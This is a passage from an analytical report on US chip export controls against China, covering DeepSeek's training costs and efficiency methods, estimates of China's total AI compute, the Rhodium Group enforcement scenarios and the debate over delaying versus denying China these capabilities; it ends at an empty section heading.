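In the CSIS essay, Lewis argues that China would rather buy American chips but will settle for its own, which are "good enough". On this view, banning chip sales to China gives Chinese factories customers they could not otherwise win, while banning sales of chipmaking tools limits what those factories can make. Foreign Policy In Focus, which calls the chip war a failure, concedes that the controls delayed China's access to the most advanced processes by several years. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* also finds that the restrictions have hurt China's chip production and cost American firms market share.

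The best reply uses Lewis's own point about tools. If Huawei can't get enough lithography equipment and memory to meet demand, extra customers won't make it produce many more chips, at least for several years. Selling China more Nvidia chips in that time would add to its computing power without reducing Huawei's output much. The tool controls therefore make the chip controls less likely to backfire, and Lewis's advice to keep only the tool controls gives up that advantage.

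Lewis could answer that production isn't all that matters, because scarcity pushes programmers towards CANN and lets Huawei charge more, which pays for research. Both effects are plausible, and they will matter more if CXMT expands as planned and Huawei has more chips to sell. The argument from production data is therefore strongest for the next two or three years and gets weaker after that.

The controls on chipmaking tools also have gaps. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron have continued to service machines that SMIC relies on, according to Rhodium Group. Huawei also plans to get around its lithography problem by stacking layers of processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and US rules don't control many of the bonding machines this requires. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the last quarter.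 Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack more advanced layers in 2028.

Building a chip industry takes far longer than writing an encryption product. One graduate student wrote the Snuffle encryption software, while China's chip programme is about 12 years old and its leading AI chip is still slower than one from 2022. Foreign programmers could write encryption without American help, but Huawei has needed Dutch machines, Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

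China could still get there despite the long delay. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. China would still be far behind, but if Washington wants to keep it below a fixed amount of computing power, the controls may have delayed it by only a few years.

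A chip industry may also be harder to undo than an encryption industry. American software companies recovered after Washington lifted the encryption controls, partly because foreign rivals had never displaced them in most of the market. By 2030 Chinese developers could have years of code written for Huawei's chips, and the state will still own large stakes in the factories. Beijing was already steering buyers towards domestic chips when Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

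## Technical reports on DeepSeek and other efficient models

Chinese developers can also cope with a shortage of chips by getting more out of each one. DeepSeek, an AI company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, a model that came close to the best American ones, for $5.6 million. It released a follow-up, R1, in January 2025, and days later Nvidia's market value fell by more than $600 billion in a single day. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed, since there is little point in withholding chips if good engineering can replace them.

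### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and set out the cost in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
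| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

At 2,048 chips, the total comes to about 57 days of work for the whole cluster.

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so $5.6 million isn't what DeepSeek spent. DeepSeek says the figure leaves out its earlier research and its trial runs of different designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out wages and the cost of serving users. V3 learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model.

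DeepSeek had far more than 2,048 chips. Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (CSIS, 2025) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate, based on anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times the $5.6 million figure for V3. High-Flyer had also bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the chip controls existed. The $5.6 million is a fair measure of how efficiently DeepSeek trained one model, but a company starting from nothing could not have done the same for that money.

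Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had invented the figure. A rule of thumb for the arithmetic in a training run suggests otherwise:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Spread over 2,664,000 chip-hours, this is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. An H800 can in theory do about three times as many in 16-bit arithmetic and six times as many in 8-bit, so the claim doesn't require implausibly good engineering. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts a similar figure, 2.5 million chip-hours, using a slightly different method.

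### How DeepSeek saved computing power

V3 uses a design called a mixture of experts, so it has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Many of the model's layers contain a set of small networks, the "experts", and a router sends each token to the eight that score highest for it, in addition to any experts that process every token. A conventional model of the same size would use all its weights for every token and need 18 times as much arithmetic. It would probably also perform better, so the real saving in arithmetic is smaller than 18-fold.

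If a router favours a few experts, the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by penalising imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's score slightly after every training step, lowering it if the expert had too much work and raising it if it had too little.

DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit. An 8-bit number covers a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force crude rounding of all the values that share its scale. DeepSeek limited this error by giving each small group of values its own scale. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running totals into 32-bit arithmetic at short intervals.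 In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit version's.

The third method, compressed attention, mainly saves memory when the model is running. A language model produces each new token using stored data about every earlier token, and in a long conversation this data can take up much of a chip's memory. V3 keeps a short summary of each token's data and reconstructs the rest when needed.

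DeepSeek's scheduling of communication between chips bears most directly on the export controls, because slower data exchange was the H800's main handicap. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips constantly sent tokens to one another. DeepSeek found that communicating would take about as long as calculating, so a chip that did them in turn would calculate only about half the time. Its schedule, DualPipe, makes each chip calculate on one batch of data while it exchanges another. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four servers, because the links between servers carried less than a third as much data as the links inside them.

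American researchers have since reproduced some of these results. CSIS reports that American companies had already found some of the methods and kept them private, and that other methods were new.

### The export rule that V3 tested

Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s to China until the autumn of 2023. Officials had expected the October 2022 rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a replacement. According to CSIS, Nvidia turned finished A100s into lawful A800s by blowing some of the fuses built into its chips to isolate manufacturing defects. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood its mistake by December 2022, but it did not correct the rule until October 2023. V3 is therefore good evidence that the first version of the rule failed, but much weaker evidence about the version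 that replaced it.

The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that much of DeepSeek's engineering makes sense mainly for chips with slow connections. A company with H100s would have had less reason to do it. This supports DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on H800s, and suggests the claim was not a cover for smuggled H100s. It does not necessarily support DeepSeek's account of R1, which some Chinese media said DeepSeek had trained on H100s.

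If the stricter rule had come first, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which are about 6.7 times slower at arithmetic than H100s, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim. Training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken a little over a year instead of 57 days. But SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s by early 2025, enough to train V3 in about a month. So the stricter rule would not have kept DeepSeek from training V3, but it would have made the experiments that led to the model slower or more expensive.

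### Tencent's model and the H20

*Whack-a-Chip* had already argued in 2024 that Chinese companies could train excellent models on H20s. In it, Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied Tencent's open-weight model Hunyuan-Large. They read Tencent's published code and papers to work out which chips could have run the code, but did not train anything themselves.

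They ruled out AMD's chips because the code uses a communications library that works only with Nvidia's. The code also uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported only since the A100's generation, and a direct memory connection that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. The A100, H100 and H20 all meet these requirements, so the claim that Tencent used H20s rests on a statement in the file that accompanies the code. A company with smuggled chips would have a reason to name a lawful one, but the statement is easier to believe because Tencent researchers had openly named A100s and H100s in work on other models.

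The paper doesn't give the number of H20s, the training time or the cost, so it can't show how much the weaker chips held Tencent back. It also puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is far too high for arithmetic speed. Hunyuan-Large matched or beat only other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The evidence supports the claim that a rich company with enough H20s could train a strong open model. Gupta, Walker and Reddie recommend that the US government train models on restricted hardware to find out what is possible, which would be a much better test than reading code.

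### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

John Villasenor went further in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), arguing that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress. "Scarcity fosters innovation," he wrote. Chinese engineers had to use their chips well, while American companies felt less pressure to do so because they could buy all the chips they wanted. Once China can make leading chips of its own, he argued, it will have both the chips and the better methods.

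DualPipe fits this account well, and Allen concedes that the controls pushed DeepSeek towards methods suited to the H800. But High-Flyer was obsessed with efficiency before the controls, because trading firms compete over tiny fractions of a second. American AI companies also had strong reasons to save money on computing. RAND adds that if a lack of computing power produced better ideas, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. DeepSeek is only a partial counterexample, because it had 10,000 A100s.

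In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3 wasn't unusually cheap to train. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 appeared about a year after the American models it resembled, and he estimated that it was worse than them by about as much as if it had been trained with half the computing power. On the normal trend, V3 would therefore cost about one-eighth as much to train. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on the comparable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, one-eighth is less than $4 million, and V3 cost more than that.

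The calculation is rough, and Amodei runs a DeepSeek competitor and wants stricter controls. Brookings discloses that it receives money from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. But the trend in costs began long before DeepSeek existed, and the controls can't have caused it.

Asked about funding in July 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. CSIS attributes this to the use of H800s instead of H100s. That is hard to reconcile with the V3 report, where DeepSeek says it hid nearly all the communication overhead, so Liang may have had other handicaps in mind too. DeepSeek also had to stop accepting new users for a time after R1 made it famous. It blamed cyberattacks,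 but Allen thinks it had too few chips to serve everyone.

Villasenor could be right that scarcity changes what engineers work on, and the controls could still have held DeepSeek back overall. Settling this would require knowing what the same engineers would have done with more H100s. Allen also points out that TSMC couldn't make enough chips to satisfy Nvidia's customers. Every chip Nvidia didn't sell to China went to someone else, usually in the United States, so the controls helped American developers even where they did nothing to slow Chinese ones.

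### When training gets cheaper for everyone

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better methods make AI training about six times more efficient each year. Other estimates are lower. The eight-month halving that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, which RAND also uses, is just under threefold a year. A simple model shows what such gains do to a race between two developers:

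effective compute = computing power × efficiency

Suppose an American developer has ten units of computing power and a Chinese developer has one. After a sixfold improvement available to both, they have 60 and 6 units of effective compute. The American developer is still ahead by a factor of ten, but the Chinese one can train much better models than before and has covered most of the distance to its rival's old position. The time it needs to get there is:

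lag in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag with a tenth of the computing power | Lag with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold, from better methods alone | 15 months | 31 months |
| 24-fold, if both developers also quadruple their computing power | 9 months | 17 months |

The fourfold growth rate is the one Ansari reports for the training of leading models. Faster progress shortens the lag even if the ratio between the two developers stays the same, so a Chinese model can trail by only a few months despite a large disadvantage in chips. On the faster assumption, an eight-month lag corresponds to about an eightfold disadvantage in effective compute.

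Chinese and American companies don't benefit equally from every improvement. DeepSeek publishes most of its methods and the leading American companies publish few of theirs, which favours the Americans. But DualPipe helps owners of H800s more than owners of H100s, because the H100's faster connections leave less waiting time to save. Improvements like this reduce the damage the controls do.

Efficiency gains, like faster chips, do the most to undermine the aim of denying China a fixed ability. At a sixfold gain each year, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 460 in three years, fewer than the roughly 760 that a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule. These gains do much less to stop American developers from reaching each new ability first.

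This depends on developers spending what they save on better models. Amodei says they always do, and DeepSeek has done so. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, the larger of the two models it previewed in April 2026, on 33 trillion tokens, and the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights to process each token. By the rule of thumb above, the training took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3's.

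Later evidence from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helps the critics. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. By Kaplan's account, the training run of a leading model can now be done with the "few tens of thousands of chips" that Amodei argued in early 2025 the controls were never meant to keep from China.

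But a company has to discover the algorithms first, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. RAND compares the process to chemistry, where researchers try many mixtures and discard most. A developer with ten times the chips can test ten times as many ideas, or test them at a larger scale, and can also serve more users. The controls now probably do more to limit research and the number of users served than to prevent any single training run. This makes their effect harder to see, because a rival can copy the finished method without repeating the failures.

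### How far behind Chinese models are in December 2026

How Chinese and open-weight models compare with American and closed ones depends partly on who measures them. DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with American models on standard reasoning tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model on tasks it had chosen in advance, some of them not public. It later published an *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), another Chinese open-weight model. NDTV reported a separate estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

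| Chinese model | Date | Lag behind the best American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 7 to 10 months | Amodei |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Leading open-weight models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

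CAISI's tests help explain the disagreement over V4-Pro. The model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on published maths contests, where both scored above 90 per cent. On a private test that involved rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide. CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, and a large gap would make the department's export controls look effective. But CAISI committed to the tests beforehand, so it couldn't have picked them to suit the result.

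Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had equally mixed results in July 2026. It scored 1,679 in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. A 48-point lead means users would prefer its work about 57 per cent of the time. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 also tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a broader ranking of text, at a much lower price. But it lagged far behind the best Western models on very hard mathematics and did much worse than the leading American models in the British and American hacking tests.

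By most of these measures, the gap has not grown since V3, and it may have shrunk. The British institute put it at six to ten months for most of 2025. This is awkward for supporters of the controls, since Allen predicted in 2025 that their greatest effects were still to come. Smuggled and rented chips may partly explain why the gap has not grown, as may faster progress everywhere, which shortens the lag without improving China's relative position. The gap could also widen again, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it may reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models take effect.

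DeepSeek is no longer the only company offering cheap service. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged about 4 per cent of what OpenAI charged for a comparable reasoning model, according to RAND. By May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, depending on the test.

### The chips behind DeepSeek's newest models

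DeepSeek has been less open about V4's hardware than it was about V3's. According to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), the company reported testing V4's method for spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Huawei says DeepSeek used its chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, but DeepSeek hasn't said whether it also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. An unnamed Trump administration official has alleged that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but hasn't explained publicly how the government knows.

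The evidence that DeepSeek runs its models on Huawei's chips is much better. In December 2026 it published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on those chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026) reports that the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds for requests averaging 98,400 tokens. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2 per cent of that input from earlier requests, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens on average before answering.

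V4's design also makes it easier to run on weak hardware. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per new token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, and a tenth of the memory for stored text. A Chinese analyst quoted by 崔 argues that running models on Huawei's chips would free more powerful ones for training. If so, Huawei's chips could help Chinese developers compete at the frontier well before anyone trains a frontier model on them. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

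### Methods, weights and the encryption analogy

The encryption analogy holds very well for published methods and models. Efficient methods spread much as encryption algorithms did. DeepSeek described DualPipe in a public paper that no export rule can withdraw. Published weights can't be withdrawn either, and anyone who downloads them gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it.

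128-bit encryption is good enough once a user has it. A rival with ten times as many computers still can't break it, and a better cipher would add little. Companies and armies compete using AI models, so one with last year's model may lose to one with this year's. Controls that only delay a copy would have been nearly useless for encryption once the copy arrived, but a six-month delay in AI could be useful every year. The delay matters less for some uses. A hacker, for example, needs a model good enough to find one unpatched flaw, and may not care whether a better one exists.

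Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the delay even when the stronger model's methods and weights are unpublished. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong because early DeepSeek models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT, though they could also have learned this from ChatGPT output on the web. Allen compares the danger to a drug industry without patents, where companies can sell drugs that others paid to develop. Distillation requires a better model to copy, so on its own it can help a developer catch up but not take the lead.

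The United States could try to control AI software directly, but *Whack-a-Chip* warns that the courts might stop it. The paper cites the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Bernstein case, which is a weaker precedent than the paper suggests because the court withdrew that opinion.

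## Estimates of China's total compute and of what enforcement would change

Better algorithms multiply the computing power a developer already has, so China's total matters a lot. The usual estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In the spring of 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates on consecutive days, one based on counting chips and the other on the work that chips do, and both arrived at that number. It is about a seventh of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers have sold.

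### Counting the chips

Zakaria made the first estimate by adding up four channels.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
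| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The low and high ends of the range for the total match the sums of the four channels' low and high ends. That range would be right only if Zakaria's errors went in the same direction in all four channels. If the errors are unrelated, some should cancel out, and the range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

However, some of the ranges for single channels look too narrow. Zakaria is most confident about legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies, and counts about 238,000 A800s and H800s. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which uses SemiAnalysis's data, counts 790,000. If the mix of the two chips is the same as in Zakaria's count, the higher count would add about 360,000 H100-equivalents and put legal purchases far above the top of Zakaria's range. The smuggling estimate is also sensitive to new evidence. Zakaria's median for 2025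 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges became public.

Zakaria also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, arguing that data takes too long to travel, but this is probably wrong. The chips in a cluster have to exchange data quickly with each other, but the engineers can be thousands of miles away. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia.

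### Counting the work

Corvino started from what Chinese AI systems do all day: answering chatbot users, serving business customers, ranking videos, analysing surveillance footage and so on. The calculation comes down to one line:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 237,000 H100-equivalents would have to run around the clock to do this work. Corvino assumes that 55 per cent of the chips set up to serve users are busy at any moment, which puts their total at about 431,000. Corvino estimates that another 128,000 train models, based on DeepSeek's published chip-hours for V3. Corvino raised those hours by half in case DeepSeek had understated them, then used the result to estimate a year's training at about 20 companies and state bodies.

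Those chips come to only 559,000. The last step multiplies them by five, on the assumption that 20 per cent of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at a given moment, while the rest are in transit, in reserve or waiting for a job. Corvino based the 20 per cent on conversations and on the range others commonly suggest. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent.

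The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. If only 20 per cent of all chips are busy, the total is the number of busy chips divided by 0.20. The busy chips are 237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 for training, so the total would be roughly 1.4 million. Corvino instead divided a number that already included the idle chips among those serving users.

The two estimates agree partly by luck, because they don't count quite the same thing. Corvino's total covers chips that China has bought, while more than a third of the chips in Zakaria's total are rented. Still, their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement among the smuggling estimates, because Zakaria and Corvino used little of the same data and didn't compare results until both had finished. Zakaria claims only to be within an order of magnitude, which is about as much precision as the evidence supports.

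Chinese government figures provide another rough check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops (788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second) in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a later government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of the year, or about 1.6 million H100s if it used the same measure. That is close to the 1.8 million in Zakaria's three channels inside China. But the total would have had to double in six months, so the two figures may cover different sets of chips.

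### Five per cent, a seventh or a third

Epoch AI's estimate is much lower. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. That was less than any one of the top American cloud companies owned, and the Chinese share had been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese chips from makers other than Huawei. Adding Zakaria's figures for all three brings the total back to about 2.7 million, so the two estimates are compatible. But Zakaria took most of the sales figures from Epoch AI, so neither estimate confirms the other.

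Chip ownership can also be a misleading measure of how much compute American companies use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs.

The American advantage depends heavily on which of these things an analyst compares:

- CSIS forecast that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, about three times as many. This counts a slow H20 as a whole chip and leaves out smuggled and rented chips.
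- By Epoch AI's estimates of ownership, five American companies have more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, about 14 times China's share.
- Setting the same five companies' chips against everything that Zakaria thinks Chinese firms can use gives a ratio of about five.

Recent estimates fall between the last two. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the American advantage at roughly sevenfold. Anyone who quotes a ratio without saying what it compares can make the controls look nearly useless or very effective.

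In the same month Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". Zakaria's figures imply 52 per cent. Grunewald's estimate is more recent, and another year of Huawei's production would tend to lower the share. Again, the two estimates aren't independent, because Zakaria built on Grunewald and Fist's smuggling model. Grunewald and Fist's own paper for CNAS (2025) gave a median of only 10 per cent of China's new training capacity, but it left out rented chips and covered only chips that China acquired in 2024.

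Most of the detailed counts, apart from Grunewald's, stop at about the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for 2026. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that sum would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents, though some of the servers contain no AI chips.

### Large leaks and high prices

Chinese companies have only a fraction of the computing power that American companies have, even counting smuggled and rented chips. So the controls can matter even if those chips provide about half of China's computing power.

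Prices are a more direct measure of whether Chinese buyers want chips they can't get. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 26 November that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. This is strong evidence of both leakage and scarcity. Buyers in Shenzhen with the right contacts can find a banned server, but a company paying that price gets only a fifth or a sixth as many chips for its money as an American rival.

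This is far above the markup of at most about 100 per cent that researchers found through 2025. Prices began to rise before BIS published its rule on remote access on 16 November. A week earlier, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) had reported a black-market price of $2.8 million, as Nvidia told its cloud partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese. These are asking prices, and $3.4 million is the top of the range. But a worldwide shortage of chips can't explain the gap between Chinese and American prices, because it would raise both.

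CSIS makes a better objection, that national totals matter less than how many chips a country can put into one project. China doesn't need as many chips as the United States has to train one model as good as America's best. CSIS thought China could already match a cluster of 100,000 chips, and perhaps later ones of 300,000 to 500,000. A total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is enough for that in theory, though many of the chips are slow, scattered or already in use serving customers. On this view, the controls would have most of their effect later, once a single model needed millions of chips. Kaplan's account of how little computing power Anthropic's recent models needed gives some reason to doubt that this will happen soon.

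### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on 2 December 2026, estimates how Washington's next decisions could change the gap in computing power between the United States and China. They measure the gap by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese firms, including smuggled and rented chips.

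In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how fast China increases its own chip production. The last column of the table gives the 2030 gap in months, calculated with the lag formula used earlier for efficient models. The shorter lag assumes effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and the longer one assumes it grows sixfold.

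| Policy | Chinese production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Lag in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | Weak growth | 7 times | 5 times | 6–11 months |
| Deal | Strong growth | 7 times | 3 times | 4–7 months |
| Enforcement | Weak growth | 12 times | 17 times | 11–19 months |
| Enforcement | Strong growth | 12 times | 5 times | 6–11 months |

If the American total is the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms have about 40 per cent less computing power in 2027 under enforcement than under the deal. In 2030 they have 70 per cent less if Chinese production grows slowly and 40 per cent less if it grows quickly. By the lag formula, the sevenfold gap under the deal in 2027 corresponds to a lag of 7 to 13 months, and the twelvefold gap under enforcement to 9 to 17 months. Enforcement therefore adds only two to four months to the lag that year.

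The two scenarios also seem to assume that policy has little effect on how much compute China's factories can add. Strong domestic production raises China's total from a fifth of America's to a third with a deal, and from a seventeenth to a fifth with enforcement. Both increases are about 13 or 14 per cent of the American total, though the published multiples are rounded.

Lewis and Jensen Huang would reject that assumption. If they are entirely right that enforcement speeds up Chinese production, so that a deal brings weak growth and enforcement brings strong growth, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Enforcement would still give the United States a wider lead in 2027, but it would also leave China with a much stronger chip industry. If production hardly responds to policy, enforcement produces the larger gap in every year. The production data make a small response more likely,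 at least for the next few years.

A ratio also doesn't show who controls the chips. Under the deal, part of the Chinese total would be rented chips, which Washington could cut off. Goujon and Reynolds think either policy would first require closing off smuggling and unregulated renting. They expect neither scenario to happen in full, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence at the White House will keep the government from committing to either.

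### Delay and denial

An export control can keep China from ever getting a capability or only delay when China gets it. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that the controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership, and wants Washington to combine narrower restrictions with steady investment in American innovation.

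Many supporters would accept the first half of that. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues that they "delay and degrade" China's ability to build advanced AI and don't have to be perfect (FDD 2025). It says the delay gives the United States time to expand the supply of components from allies, improve enforcement and put AI to use faster than China does. The idea predates the chip controls. Lewis recalls in the CSIS essay that in the early 2000s the Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in computer processors.

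A few months' delay matters a great deal if something decisive happens during those months. Goujon and Reynolds trace much of the dispute to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Anthropic and many China hawks think that AI may be only months away from doing this without human intervention, and that whoever gets there first could gain a decisive lead. Anthropic also argues that the United States can slow its own development for safety's sake only if China slows down too. Huang treats self-improvement as part of the ordinary progress of AI. If he is right, a few months' lead in 2027 has no special importance, and who makes the world's chips in the 2030s matters more.

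People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about whether the controls have failed, because they expect powerful AI at different times. Someone who expects it by 2028 should care most about the 2027 column, where enforcement does better no matter how fast Chinese production grows. For someone who expects it in 2040, neither column matters much, and strengthening Huawei should be the greater worry. Anthropic and Nvidia both have a financial stake in the answer.

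The United States also has to use the time it gains. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States would benefit from having far more chips to run models on, provided it used this advantage strategically. If American companies and the government do little with the extra months, the delay will have cost Nvidia its Chinese sales and achieved little.

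### The missing comparison

These estimates can't show how much the controls have achieved, because none of them shows how much computing power China would have had without controls. The counts cover what China has with controls in place, and both of Rhodium Group's scenarios include controls of some kind.

Part of the gap would exist without the controls, because American companies have more money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese developers' shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as to the controls. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI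 and Anthropic do together. The controls may explain some of these differences too, since companies that can't buy the best chips have less reason to budget for them and have less to sell if their models are weaker as a result.

The closest thing to an experiment was the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November 2026. Both governments were holding sales down, so this low number doesn't measure what Chinese companies would have bought in a free market. The $3.4 million asking price for a smuggled server suggests that they wanted many more American chips.

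## The policy record: who pushed to loosen or tighten the controls

The encryption controls ended because the US government repealed most of them. The chip controls came closest to repeal between May 2025 and January 2026, when the Trump administration loosened them three times. The government has since changed direction, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to writing some of the restrictions into law.

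### Three loosenings in eight months

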